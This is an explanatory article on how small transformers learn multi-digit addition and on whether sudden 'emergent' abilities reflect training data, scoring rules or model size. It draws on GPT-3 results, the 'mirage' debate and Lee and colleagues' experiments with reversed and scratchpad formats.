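# How Small Transformers Learn Arithmetic, and Whether Sudden Skills Reflect the Training Data

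## Small transformers, arithmetic and the meanings of "sudden"

A transformer is a kind of neural network that reads a sequence of symbols and predicts what comes next. Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers. Researchers also build very small ones and train them only on arithmetic. These models often get almost every sum wrong for a while, then get almost every sum right after a short stretch of further training or a modest increase in the number of examples. Large models appeared to improve in a similar way as they grew, which started a dispute over whether language models really gain abilities suddenly and, when they do, whether the training data explains it. Addition is useful for studying these questions because everyone knows the rule and a researcher can list every example the model has seen.

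### How a transformer writes a sum

A small arithmetic model typically reads the sum 128+367=495 as eleven separate characters: six digits for the two numbers, a plus sign, an equals sign and three digits for the answer. Each character is one token, the unit of text that a model reads and writes.

The network turns each token into a vector (a list of a few hundred numbers) and adds information about the token's position in the line. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every position take in information from other positions by computing a weight for each of them and adding up their contents in those proportions. A layer runs several such operations, called heads, side by side, so one head can gather the units digits while another gathers the tens. A small ordinary network then transforms the result at each position. In a decoder-only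 transformer, the type behind the GPT models, a position can draw only on itself and the positions to its left. When the model produces the first digit of the answer, it can therefore use only "128+367=".

The model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the token that actually comes next. It does this by lowering the cross-entropy loss, which for a single token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct token. If the model assigns a probability of 0.1 to each of the ten digits, the loss is 2.30, and if it assigns 0.9 to the correct digit, the loss is 0.11. Each training step computes the average loss on a batch of text and changes all the network's weights slightly in the direction that reduces it.

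The average loss over a whole line never reaches zero, even for a model that adds perfectly, because the researcher drew the 128 and the 367 at random and no model can predict them. Some experiments avoid this by computing the loss on only part of the line. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026), for instance, uses only the final answer token.

To answer a sum, the model writes one token, appends it to the input and runs again. It writes the 4, then the 9, then the 5, and it cannot go back and correct the 4. Researchers grade the result in two main ways. Exact-match accuracy is the share of problems in which every digit is right. Digit accuracy is the share of answer digits that are right, measured separately at each position. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) uses digit accuracy to follow small transformers as they learn to add four numbers. An answer of 485 to the sum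 above fails on exact match but has two of its three digits right. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue that the reported jumps in large models come from the choice of scoring rule.

### Carries

The school method starts from the right. Eight plus seven is 15, so write 5 and carry 1. Two plus six plus the carried 1 is 9, with nothing to carry. One plus three is 4. In symbols, with positions counted from the units digit and a first carry of zero,

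$$C_i = (A_i + B_i + \text{carry}_i) \bmod 10, \qquad \text{carry}_{i+1} = \left\lfloor \frac{A_i + B_i + \text{carry}_i}{10} \right\rfloor .$$

Each step needs only two digits and a carry. But the usual way of writing a sum, called the plain format, puts the highest digit of the answer first, so the model has to produce that digit before writing any of the steps it may depend on. For example, 132+367=499, but 133+367=500. Raising one units digit by one changes every digit of the answer, because a carry now passes from the units through the tens into the hundreds. A run of neighbouring positions that a carry passes through is called a carry chain.

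Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*. Any procedure that starts with the highest digit of the sum needs access to every digit of both numbers from the outset. Suppose it ignored one digit of the first number. If that number's other digits are all zeros and the second number is all nines, the ignored digit alone determines whether the sum gains an extra digit at the front, so the procedure must sometimes fail.

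The plain format is still possible for a transformer, because attention gives the model access to all six input digits at the equals sign. But the proof does show that the first output digit is a more complicated function in the plain format than it needs to be. This complication rarely matters, because with random digits the units column can affect the hundreds digit only when the two tens digits add up to exactly nine, which happens in one sum out of ten. A model that ignored the units digits could still get the hundreds digit right in about 95% of cases, so a model could be nearly right for a long time.

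Researchers commonly make the job easier in two ways. They can reverse the digits of the answers in the training data, so that the units digit comes first and 128+367=495 becomes 128+367=594. Or they can add a scratchpad, which is training text with the digit sums and carries written out before the answer.

### The usual test model, and why researchers start from nothing

Much of the work uses NanoGPT, a compact open-source version of the GPT design, or something close to it. Lee and colleagues train a version with six layers, each with six attention heads, that represents each token as a vector of length 384. Each layer has about $12 \times 384^2$ weights, so the six layers have roughly 10.6 million. GPT-3 has 175 billion, about 16,000 times as many.

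For plain and reversed sums, Lee and colleagues train for 5,000 steps, each on 256 stretches of text that are 256 characters long. A sum takes up 13 to 15 characters, so a run covers about 23 million sums. If the training set holds 10,000 different sums, each appears more than two thousand times. An experimenter can therefore vary the amount of training and the number of distinct examples independently.

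Training "from scratch" means that the weights start as random numbers. The random seed determines those starting weights and the order of the data, so comparing runs that differ only in their seed shows how much of a result is due to chance. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) kept the internal weights of transformers at their random starting values and trained only the embedding layers, which translate between tokens and vectors. The models could still learn decimal addition. Some of what looks like a skill learned from the data may therefore come from finding an encoding that makes use of computations the random network could already perform.

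Researchers still train models from scratch because it gives them more control. A model trained on a large part of the web has seen an unknown number of sums in unknown formats. For numbers from 0 to 999 there are one million ordered pairs. *Making Transformers Logical* (2026) lists input pairs on that scale, trains on a chosen fraction and tests on the rest, so the model cannot answer a test sum by recalling it from training. Experimenters can also keep the model and optimiser identical across runs and change only the mix of problems. The drawback is that the results may not apply to the language models people care about, because a network that has only seen addition may learn it differently.

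### Three axes

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes two uses of the word "emergence" in an explainer. In the study of complex systems, it means that the behaviour of a whole is hard to work out from its parts, and in that sense everything a neural network learns is emergent. In the debate over language models, it came to mean abilities that appear suddenly and unpredictably with scale. The definition that made the term popular, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), requires only that an ability be absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. As CSET points out, the formal wording omits suddenness, although Wei, Tay and colleagues clearly intended it. Here emergence means the appearance of an ability that was absent or negligible at an earlier stage of training, with a smaller dataset or in a smaller model.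 How sharp the change is has to be established separately each time.

Those three comparisons correspond to three different horizontal axes.

A skill can appear suddenly over **training steps**, within a single run of one model. Two named patterns of this kind are the loss plateau, in which the loss hardly falls for a while and then drops, and grokking, in which the model starts to succeed on unseen problems long after it has fitted its training set.

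In a graph of final accuracy against the **number of distinct examples**, each point is a separate model, measured at the end of its own run. The sample threshold is the number of distinct examples around which final accuracy rises from low to high.

Along **model size**, every point is again a separate model, this time with more weights.

A jump on one axis does not imply a jump on another. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports results on two axes for the same task, addition in which a letter may stand in for a number. Over training steps, the model learns sums of plain numbers before sums with letters. Over distinct examples, success on unseen sums of plain numbers requires training on about a quarter of the $59^2$ possible pairs, or about 870. That threshold comes from comparing models after 30,000 steps each, so it does not show whether any single model improved slowly or all at once.

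The best-known graphs of emergence in large models, from Wei and colleagues, plot performance against training compute and against model size. They omit dataset size because many model families used the same number of training examples at every model size.

A sudden jump during training can also look like a jump with model size. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds per size. In one test, the models had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Within a run, the probability of the right token stayed tiny and then rose sharply between two consecutive saved copies of the model. Larger models reached this jump earlier on average. All ten runs succeeded at each of the two largest sizes, while some smaller models had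 not succeeded by the end of training. If we compared only the final models, the ability would appear to depend on size, at least partly because some runs ended before their jump.

### What the scale of the axis does

Even with the right axis, the choice of scale can create or hide a jump. In an invented learning curve, A, accuracy rises by one percentage point for every 100 extra examples. In a second invented curve, B, it rises by 25 points with every tenfold increase in the number of examples.

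| Distinct examples | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve A | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| Curve B | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |

Curve A rises steadily in a straight line on a linear axis. On a logarithmic axis, where each tenfold increase takes up the same width, it stays almost flat for two thirds of the graph and then rises steeply. Curve B is straight on the logarithmic axis, but on the linear one it reaches 75% within the first tenth of the width and then rises slowly.

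Mind Matters' *A Graph Can Tell a Story* (2023) raised this objection against Wei and colleagues, whose graphs have logarithmic axes. Its example was the line $Y = 25 + 0.3X$, which seems to have a threshold when plotted on a logarithmic axis. (Mind Matters later replaced the formula because readers complained that the line eventually passes 100% accuracy.) In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei redrew the arithmetic results on a linear axis, and accuracy still jumped between the models with 7 billion and 13 billion weights. That is a good answer for this case, because the smaller models scored close to zero, and a straight line through those scores would not rise markedly when the model size less than doubles. It is less reassuring in general, because developers train few sizes. The PaLM models, for example, have 8, 62 and 540 billion weights, and nobody knows how accuracy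 changes between those sizes.

Small models take so little compute to train that researchers can fill such gaps. It also helps to state where a rise starts and ends instead of describing its shape. Curve A rises from 10% to 90% between 1,000 and 9,000 examples, however it is plotted.

Papers on small models often call a steep rise a phase transition, after the freezing or boiling of a liquid. For that term, the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) requires two things besides steepness. A measurable quantity, preferably not test accuracy, must track the mechanism, and the change must become sharper as width, data or compute increases. Few reports of such jumps include both.

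### What it would mean for data to explain the jump

The claim that sudden skills reflect the training data can mean three things, and an experiment can support one without testing the others.

Saying that a sudden skill reflects the training data can mean that the data decides **whether** the skill appears at all. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), extending training from 5,000 to 100,000 steps brought addition and subtraction to 100%, but multiplication and division stayed at 8%, which the paper attributes to badly designed scratchpads. Under a later four-stage curriculum, long division rose to between 56% and 60% once the training text turned to it. More steps on the old data might eventually have worked, and a staged curriculum changes several things about the data at once, but the poor results after a twentyfold increase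 in steps are fairly strong evidence that the old data was holding these skills back. This doesn't show that data alone decides. When *Making Transformers Logical* trained on only 0.4% of the possible additions, standard methods failed on unseen sums, while a network with an added constraint, called a "logical mask", did better with the same examples.

The claim can also mean that data determines **when** the skill appears, measured in training steps, number of examples or model size. In 2022, Wei and colleagues noted that an ability might emerge with less compute or fewer weights if the training data were better.

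It can also mean that the data determines how sharply the skill appears. This is the hardest of the three to test, partly because how steep a rise looks depends on the axis. Suppose a new format moves the rise in accuracy from between 1,000 and 2,000 examples to between 500 and 1,000. The skill now needs half the data, and the rise looks twice as steep on a linear axis but just as steep as before on a logarithmic one.

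Some evidence suggests that the training data affects how abruptly loss falls over training steps, but that other factors do too. Baherwani and colleagues trained transformers to predict how rows of cells evolve under fixed rules. When they made the rows longer and put fewer of them in each batch, the loss curve went from smooth to abrupt. They also trained a one-layer model on a task in which each of 16 output bits depends on three of 16 input bits. Its loss normally fell in sudden drops separated by long plateaus, but when they biased the model's attention towards the right input bits, it learned smoothly and almost at once from the same data.

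## Arithmetic in large language models and the choice of score

The public debate over sudden abilities was first about model size, and arithmetic was its first example. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3, tested eight models of the same design but different sizes on the same problems. Each prompt contained 50 solved examples, a method called few-shot prompting, and then a question such as "What is 48 plus 76?". The researchers used 2,000 random instances of each kind of problem and graded the answers by exact match.

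| Weights | Two-digit sums | Three-digit sums |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0% | 0.15% |
| 350 million | 4.1% | 0.45% |
| 760 million | 3.5% | 0.30% |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5% | 0.55% |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9% | 0.75% |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% | 0.90% |
| 13 billion | 55.5% | 8.4% |
| 175 billion | 100% | 80.4% |

On an ordinary graph, the three-digit results look like zero for models of up to 6.7 billion weights, although the smallest model got 3 of the 2,000 sums right and the 6.7-billion-weight model got 18. Accuracy then rises ninefold when the size doubles, and almost tenfold again by 175 billion weights.

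The researchers doubted that the largest model was remembering answers. They searched its training data for the three-digit test sums and found only 17 of the 2,000. Its wrong answers often lacked a carried 1, which looks more like a mistake in calculation than in recall. However, the height of the step at 13 billion parameters depends partly on the prompt. On two-digit sums, the model of that size scored 15.4% with no solved example, 73.0% with one and 55.5% with 50.

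### From a table to a definition

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) used the three-digit figures as a leading example of what it called "abrupt specific capability scaling". The loss averaged over all text falls predictably as models grow, but performance on a single task can stay near zero and then rise sharply. The paper compared this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to forecast than a particular day.

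Later that year, Wei and colleagues put arithmetic first among their eight graphs of emergent abilities. Their test mixed three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. Accuracy rose from near zero at 13 billion weights for GPT-3 and at 68 billion for LaMDA, a Google model family. This fivefold difference suggests that size isn't the only factor, and Wei and colleagues agreed. PaLM, another Google family, beat chance with 62 billion weights on 14 tasks where LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues listed better training data as a possible reason, along with design changes such as splitting numbers into single digits. Nobody had separated these causes, because repeatedly training models of that size costs too much.

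They also anticipated the objection that exact match "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". On six tasks, they found that cross-entropy loss improved among small models even while accuracy stayed flat. For arithmetic, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) had already reported that the loss on the correct answer improved smoothly with model size. But Wei and colleagues thought the choice of score was at best an incomplete explanation, because some of the jumps they found were on classification tasks, where an answer cannot be partly correct.

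### The "mirage" argument

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo turned that caution into a general explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They define an emergent ability as a change with model size that is both sharp and unpredictable, and they argue in four steps that a researcher's choice of score can produce both features.

1. As a model family grows, its loss per token falls smoothly. For illustration they use a power law, $L(N) = (N/c)^{\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of weights, $c$ is a positive constant and $\alpha$ a negative one.
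2. The probability of the right token is $p = e^{-L}$, so it rises smoothly too. (This is exact for a single token. For an average over many problems it gives only a lower bound.)
3. Exact match requires all $n$ tokens of the answer to be right. If each one succeeds or fails independently, exact-match accuracy is about $p^n$.
4. For small models $p^n$ is too low for a test of ordinary size to register, and researchers have only a few large models to test. The graph therefore shows a row of zeros and then a leap.

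For an answer of five digits, with one digit per token, the calculation gives:

| Chance that each digit is right | 20% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match accuracy | 0.03% | 3% | 59% | 95% |
| Average number of wrong digits | 4 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The number of wrong digits falls linearly as $p$ rises. Exact match rises by 3 points as $p$ goes from 20% to 50%, then by 56 points as $p$ goes from 50% to 90%. At $p = 20\%$, a model would on average get less than one answer right on a test of 2,000 sums.

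Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the four sizes of GPT-3 that OpenAI then offered to the public, using four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication. They scored the same answers in two ways. Exact-match performance on the longer answers jumped as the models grew, while token edit distance, which counts the tokens one would have to add, delete or change to reach the right answer, improved smoothly. When they enlarged the test sets, every model scored above chance even on exact match, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as $p^n$ predicts.

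Other tasks showed a similar pattern. BIG-Bench is a collection of more than 200 tests for language models. Wei had labelled by hand the BIG-Bench results that looked emergent, and more than 92% of them came from two all-or-nothing scores, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that checks only whether the model's top option is correct. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answers.

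They then deliberately produced jumps in vision models, where they knew of no earlier reports of sudden abilities. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and rebuild it, and found that the error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the images whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, the ability to rebuild images seemed to appear suddenly. They produced the same effect in transformers that classify handwritten characters by counting a success only when the model got several characters right in a row. These results show that the choice of score can make smooth progress look like a jump, but they don't show that GPT-3's jump arose that way, since exact match would also jump if the underlying skill did.

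### Running the calculation backwards

GPT-3's own figures fit the argument less neatly than one might expect. If a three-digit sum needs three right digits, and the model gets each one right independently with probability $p$, then $p$ is the cube root of the exact-match accuracy. This gives 11% for the smallest model, 21% at 6.7 billion weights, 44% at 13 billion and 93% at 175 billion. So $p$ gains about ten points over a fiftyfold increase in size, then 23 points when the size doubles. About half of the answers have four digits, but the fourth roots (20%, 31%, 54% and 95%) also jump between 6.7 billion and 13 billion weights. The lowest figures are rough because they rest on a handful of right answers.

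On these numbers, raising $p$ to a power makes the jump look steeper, but the curve for $p$ itself also bends. With answers this short, the power can't explain the whole jump, because $p$ has to climb from 46% to 97% for exact match on three digits to go from 10% to 90%. The re-scored curves can't show whether the underlying improvement is sudden either, because only four models were available, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion weights, and nearly the whole jump in the 2020 table lies between the last two.

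The digits are also not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues concede in a footnote. One missed carry can make several digits wrong. In 4567+1434=6001, a model that forgets the carry from the units column writes 5991, which has three wrong digits. If all digits always failed together, exact match would equal $p$, and at $p = 0.9$ a five-digit answer would be right 90% of the time instead of 59%. To the extent that errors cluster like this, $p^n$ overstates how much exact match distorts the curve.

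In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), Bie, Dick and colleagues studied additions by large commercial models and found that carrying mistakes concentrate in "close carries". These are columns that add up to exactly 9 or 10, including any carry coming in, so the decision to carry is borderline. About a fifth of columns are close carries. If a model fails at each one independently with probability $q$, it gets a sum with $n$ close carries right with probability $(1-q)^n$. With a failure rate of 5%, for example, it would get only 46% of sums with 15 close carries right. Bie and colleagues checked the prediction on sums with 15 close carries, which typically have about 75 digits. The position of the first carry error often followed the prediction closely, though several models made fewer mistakes than predicted at the last close carry. Multiplying probabilities therefore seems reasonable, at least for long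 sums, if $n$ counts the difficult steps instead of all the digits. Multiplication problems bring a further complication. According to the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), models can get the first digit of an answer right and the last digit wrong, even though the last ought to be easier.

Even if edit distance improved smoothly, that would not show whether the skill itself grew smoothly, because edit distance is averaged over every digit of every sum. Suppose models learned sums without carries in one leap, sums with one carry in another, and so on. If the leaps came at different model sizes, the average would still improve gradually. The total loss on ordinary text may be smooth for the same reason. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that averaging can also mislead in the opposite way, because combining easy and hard problems can create an apparent threshold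 that neither group shows alone.

### Whether partial credit is worth having

In response to the mirage argument, Wei argued that exact match is often the score people want. The answer to 15 + 23 is 38, and a grader could give 37 more credit than −2.591, but Wei considers such partial credit unhelpful and any rule for awarding it arbitrary.

A model's apparent skill at multiplication can depend heavily on the scoring rule. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested several small open models on 16,991 multiplication problems. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% right, but its wrong answers missed the true product by only 1.1% on average. It looks mediocre under exact match and would look almost flawless under a score based on closeness. When its tens digit was wrong, the digit still had the right parity (odd or even) 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% expected by chance. These measures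 all describe the same outputs, and there is no mathematical reason to treat any one of them as the true measure of skill.

Wei's other point, about prediction, is harder to answer. A smooth score would be very valuable if researchers could measure it on small models and use it to forecast when a large model will start getting sums exactly right. Wei had seen no substantial evidence that anyone could do this, and the cross-entropy curves in the 2022 paper had not made it possible. Some tasks also show an abrupt change under a smooth score, as cross-entropy loss does on transliteration from the phonetic alphabet. CSET adds that Schaeffer and colleagues developed their alternative scores only after others had found the jumps, so they were explaining known results.

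In the Windows on Theory post *Emergent abilities and grokking*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts the calculation but rejects the conclusion that emergence is just a mirage. He imagines an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump grows steadily with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Many real tasks, especially those that need a long chain of reasoning, are like a row of hurdles that the athlete must clear without a single fall. People often cannot list the steps of such a task before somebody has solved it, so a developer could predict the next model's loss precisely and still not know which new tasks it will solve. Addition is about the most favourable case for Schaeffer and colleagues' argument, since everyone knows its steps in advance.

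### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

The mirage paper by Schaeffer and colleagues won an outstanding-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. According to CSET, the science committee of the US House of Representatives wrote that the paper had "debunked" the earlier work. But Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some of the reported emergent abilities appear to come from researchers' analyses, and they explicitly allowed that language models may have emergent abilities.

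Most later reviews take a similar position. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, conclude that changing the score removes the jumps on some tasks but not others. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still calls the suddenness contested. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also accepts the metric explanation for only some cases, citing sharp changes in continuous scores, in the loss on single examples and in the network's internal representations. Much of this newer evidence, such as the probability jumps that Baherwani and colleagues found in the Pythia models, comes from tracking individual training runs. It concerns changes over training steps, so it is of little help in judging whether GPT-3's jump with model size was more than an effect of scoring. However, experiments that repeat training with many seeds have found results that fall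 into two clusters even under a continuous score.

The sizes in the 2020 table are now out of date. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights scored between 98.5% and 100% on simple addition without special training in arithmetic. The GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion weights scored 11.9% on two-digit sums. The newer models were trained on far more text, but they also differ in design, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from data. We can tell that addition doesn't require a fixed number of weights.

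The large commercial models of 2025 still made errors on long sums when they worked without tools. Bie and colleagues asked models to add 100 random pairs of numbers at each length from 1 to 100 digits and write only the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most models already made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits. In most of the wrong answers, the model had either misaligned the digits of the two numbers or mishandled a carry. Together these two faults explained 62.9% of the errors made by GPT-5, 87.9% of those made by Claude Opus 4.1 and 92.4% of those made by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, but it sometimes failed to use the tool or copied the result incorrectly.

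Writing out intermediate steps before the answer also helps. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports exact-match accuracy on the first 15 significant digits. From minimal to maximal reasoning, GPT-5's score rose from 76.6% to 98.4% on addition and from 14.2% to 97.8% on multiplication. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained less on multiplication, rising from 20.6% to 42.2%. The makers of these models have since released stronger ones.

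## Three-digit addition under different data formats

Lee and colleagues trained NanoGPT from scratch many times on the same additions written in four formats. They found that the format can shift the point at which performance suddenly improves, although part of this effect comes from details that have little to do with arithmetic.

### One sum in four formats

In Lee and colleagues' reversed format, a dollar sign at each end of the line marks where an example starts and stops.

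```
Plain:      128+367=495
Reversed:   $128+367=594$
```

The simplified scratchpad lists the answer digit (A) and the carry (C) for each column, starting from the units, and then the whole answer in normal order.

```
128+367
A->5 , C->1
A->9 , C->0
A->4 , C->0.
495
```

The detailed scratchpad is much longer. It first writes each number as a list, such as [1,2,8], and states how many digits the list has. Then it gives each column a line of its own, with the digits still to be added, the answer digits found so far, the incoming carry and the column's sum. The line for the units ends with `8+7+0=15 , A->5 , C->1`. Set out as a table, the working for 128+367 is:

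| Column | Left to add | Answer so far | Carry in | Column sum | Answer digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 128 and 367 | none | 0 | 8+7+0=15 | 5 | 1 |
| Tens | 12 and 36 | 5 | 1 | 2+6+1=9 | 9 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 1 and 3 | 95 | 0 | 1+3+0=4 | 4 | 0 |

A closing line gives the finished list of digits, and the answer follows in normal order.

(The real scratchpad examples also contain labels for the question and answer, and tags around the detailed working.) In the test, the model receives only the question, so it has to produce all the working itself.

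Other researchers use "reversed" for a slightly different format. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), for example, reverses the two input numbers as well as the answer, so carries run from left to right in both.

### How many examples each format needs

Lee and colleagues trained a separate model for each format and each size of training set, and tested it on 10,000 sums that were not in that set. Their main graph plots accuracy against the number of distinct examples, so it can't show whether accuracy rose suddenly within any one run.

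| Format | Distinct examples needed for 100% | Average characters per example | Characters in that training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | not reached | 13 | – |
| Reversed | over 4,000 | 15 | over 60,000 |
| Simplified scratchpad | 2,000 | 64 | 128,000 |
| Detailed scratchpad | 1,000 | 281 | 281,000 |

The reported number of training examples needed for the reversed format varies. According to the text, the model goes from being unable to add to adding perfectly between 1,000 and 4,000 examples. The transition is at around 2,500 according to a caption in the 2023 version of the paper, while in the comparison with scratchpads, the reversed format needs more than 4,000. These figures are compatible if accuracy climbs steeply around 2,500 and the last few errors disappear only after 4,000.

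The accuracy reported for the plain format also differs between versions of the paper. In the 2023 version, it levels off slightly above 85% with 10,000 examples. In the 2024 conference version, it is 92.65% ± 2.5 points.

For the reversed format, a fourfold increase in examples takes the model from failure to near-perfect accuracy. This rise is steep, but Lee and colleagues plot only exact-match accuracy, so their graph doesn't show whether models below the threshold already got some of the digits right. They also sampled each character from the model's slightly sharpened predicted probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one. A model that spreads its probability over several digits will therefore sometimes write a wrong one even if it ranks the right one first.

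The amount of training also differed across formats. The scratchpad models trained for 50,000 steps on smaller batches of longer text, about 820 million characters in total, compared with 330 million for the other two formats. But because scratchpad examples are long, the detailed-scratchpad runs covered only about 3 million sums, counting repeats, while the reversed runs covered about 22 million. So although a detailed-scratchpad model needs fewer distinct sums and trains on fewer sums in total, it processes more text.

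### The dollar sign

The reversed format also puts dollar signs around each sum, which the plain format does not. When Lee and colleagues added dollar signs to the plain sums, accuracy with 10,000 examples rose from 88.17% to 97.76%. Padding the numbers with zeros to a fixed length, as in 112+029=0141, had almost the same effect (97.74%). The reversed format reached 99.97% in the 2023 version, so adding dollar signs to the plain sums closes about four fifths of the gap between the two formats at this number of examples. When both formats have dollar signs, the reversed one still does better, especially when examples are scarce.

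The 2024 version breaks down the plain model's accuracy by number length. The model got 97.0% of sums right when both numbers had three digits, 61.2% when the second number had two digits, and 27.8% when a one-digit number followed a two-digit one. Sums with at least one number under three digits make up about 19% of a uniform test, but weighting the scores by frequency shows that they account for roughly two thirds of the errors. With the reversed format, accuracy was at least 94% for every combination of lengths.

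The plain model's main difficulty at 10,000 examples was therefore numbers of different lengths, not long carries. It isn't clear why a delimiter helps so much, but Lee and colleagues suspect that some combinations of lengths were too rare in the training data. They also found that a solved sum placed before the question improved a plain model's accuracy, and that a wrongly solved sum helped almost as much. This suggests that the added sum helps by showing where one example ends and the next begins.

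### Which input digits each answer digit needs

Lee and colleagues explain the advantage of reversed answers with two lemmas. The first is the result that any procedure starting from the highest digit needs all $2n$ digits of two $n$-digit numbers before it writes anything. The second states that a procedure starting from the units can compute each digit from only the two digits in that column and the carry from the previous one. The school method works this way, which proves the second lemma.

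For three-digit numbers, the first character of a plain answer depends on six digits, which have a million possible combinations. The units-first rule uses only two digits and a carry, so it has $10 \times 10 \times 2 = 200$ cases, which are the same in every column.

The reversed format doesn't include the carry, but the model can work it out from what it has already written. A column produces a carry exactly when its answer digit is smaller than the sum of its two input digits. In 128+367, the units digit of the answer is 5, which is smaller than 8+7, so there is a carry. The simplified scratchpad includes the carry, so the model can skip this step, and the detailed scratchpad also includes the column's sum. The order of the thresholds is consistent with this, because each format leaves the model less to work out than the previous one did to produce the next character.

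The lemmas show that a simple procedure exists, but not that training will find it. To test what the models had learned, Lee and colleagues gave a trained model a question, replaced the first two digits of the answer with random wrong ones, and looked at the third digit it produced. The reversed model got the third digit right 81.26% of the time and was never off by more than one. This is what one would expect of a model that adds the column correctly but sometimes misjudges the carry.

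The plain model got the third digit right only 49.88% of the time. The third digit of a plain answer is the units digit, which depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, yet the model had evidently come to rely on the digits it had just written. A smaller change had little effect on the plain model. When only the middle digit was off by one, it still got the units digit right 99.85% of the time, while the reversed model got its third digit right 90.47% of the time.

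*Discovering Learning-Friendly Generation Orders for Sequential Computation* (2025) also supports the idea that output order matters. Its automatic search trains a small transformer on a mixture of differently ordered answers and picks the orders whose loss falls fastest early in training. The search rediscovered the reversed order without using any information about carries. This evidence is about learning speed in training steps, not the number of examples needed, which Lee and colleagues' thresholds measure.

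The models in *Making Transformers Logical* produce all the digits of the answer in a single pass, so there is no output order. The standard methods that failed on unseen additions in that paper had 4,000 examples, or 0.4% of a million pairs. The reversed NanoGPT was nearly perfect with about as many, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to attribute the whole gap to output order.

Reversal does not always help, and in some 2026 experiments plain sums beat reversed ones. Lee and colleagues found reversal "not particularly effective in multiplication". The units digit of a product is easy, but the tens digit of a product such as 66×76 combines two smaller products and a carry that can be much larger than 1.

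### Which sums go into the training set

The experiments above used a training set that Lee and colleagues had balanced. If both numbers were drawn uniformly from 0 to 999, only about one sum in 10,000 would add two one-digit numbers. The paper gives 0.01% as the probability of selecting a one-digit number, but that probability is about 1%, and 0.01% is the probability that both numbers have one digit.

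The number of carries is also unevenly distributed. Based on the probability of a carry in each column, about 17% of sums in a uniform sample have no carry, 36% have one, 34% have two and 14% have three.

Their set of 10,000 sums contains all 100 one-digit sums, 900 two-digit sums (some of which add a one-digit number to a two-digit number) and 9,000 three-digit sums. It has 2,500 examples for each number of carries from zero to three. To test the effect of this balancing, they compared sampling methods on zero-padded plain sums.

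| Accuracy on | Uniform | Lengths balanced | Carries balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sums | 97.74% | 98.13% | 98.29% |
| Two-digit sums | 96.20% | 99.70% | 99.70% |
| Sums with no carry | 95.88% | 98.87% | 98.38% |
| Sums with one carry | 98.61% | 98.64% | 97.56% |
| Sums with three carries | 94.98% | 95.93% | 98.22% |

Overall accuracy rises by about half a percentage point. The gains are in the rarer kinds of sum, where the error rate falls from 3.8% to 0.3% for two-digit sums and from 5.0% to 1.8% for sums with three carries. Carry balancing makes sums with one carry less common, and the model does slightly worse on them. A uniform test understates the gains because it contains few of the sums that benefit most.

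Balancing also changes the mix of examples in the training sets along the horizontal axis. Each set includes all 100 one-digit sums, which make up 20% of a set of 500 but 1% of a set of 10,000. Between 1,000 and 4,000 examples, where accuracy with the reversed format rises sharply, the number of three-digit sums grows from 810 to 3,540, slightly more than the fourfold increase in the total.

*When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) balances the data differently, by drawing the answer first, uniformly from 0 to 999, and then splitting it at random into two numbers. This makes every answer equally common, whereas drawing the two numbers uniformly makes mid-range answers much more frequent than very small ones.

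### What the working contributes

Lee and colleagues tested whether a scratchpad helps merely because its extra characters give the model more room to compute before it answers, rather than because its steps are informative. They replaced the steps of the detailed scratchpad with a row of "#" signs or with random characters. The models then needed more examples than with the real steps, so length alone does not explain the benefit.

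Another experiment kept the simplified scratchpad's layout and the correct final answer but made the intermediate steps false. For 686+886=1572, the correct column digits are 2, 7 and 5, and a falsified example might give 8, 1 and 2 with random carries. Models trained on random digits, random carries or both needed more examples, but they still reached full accuracy with enough training data (the tests went up to 12,000 examples).

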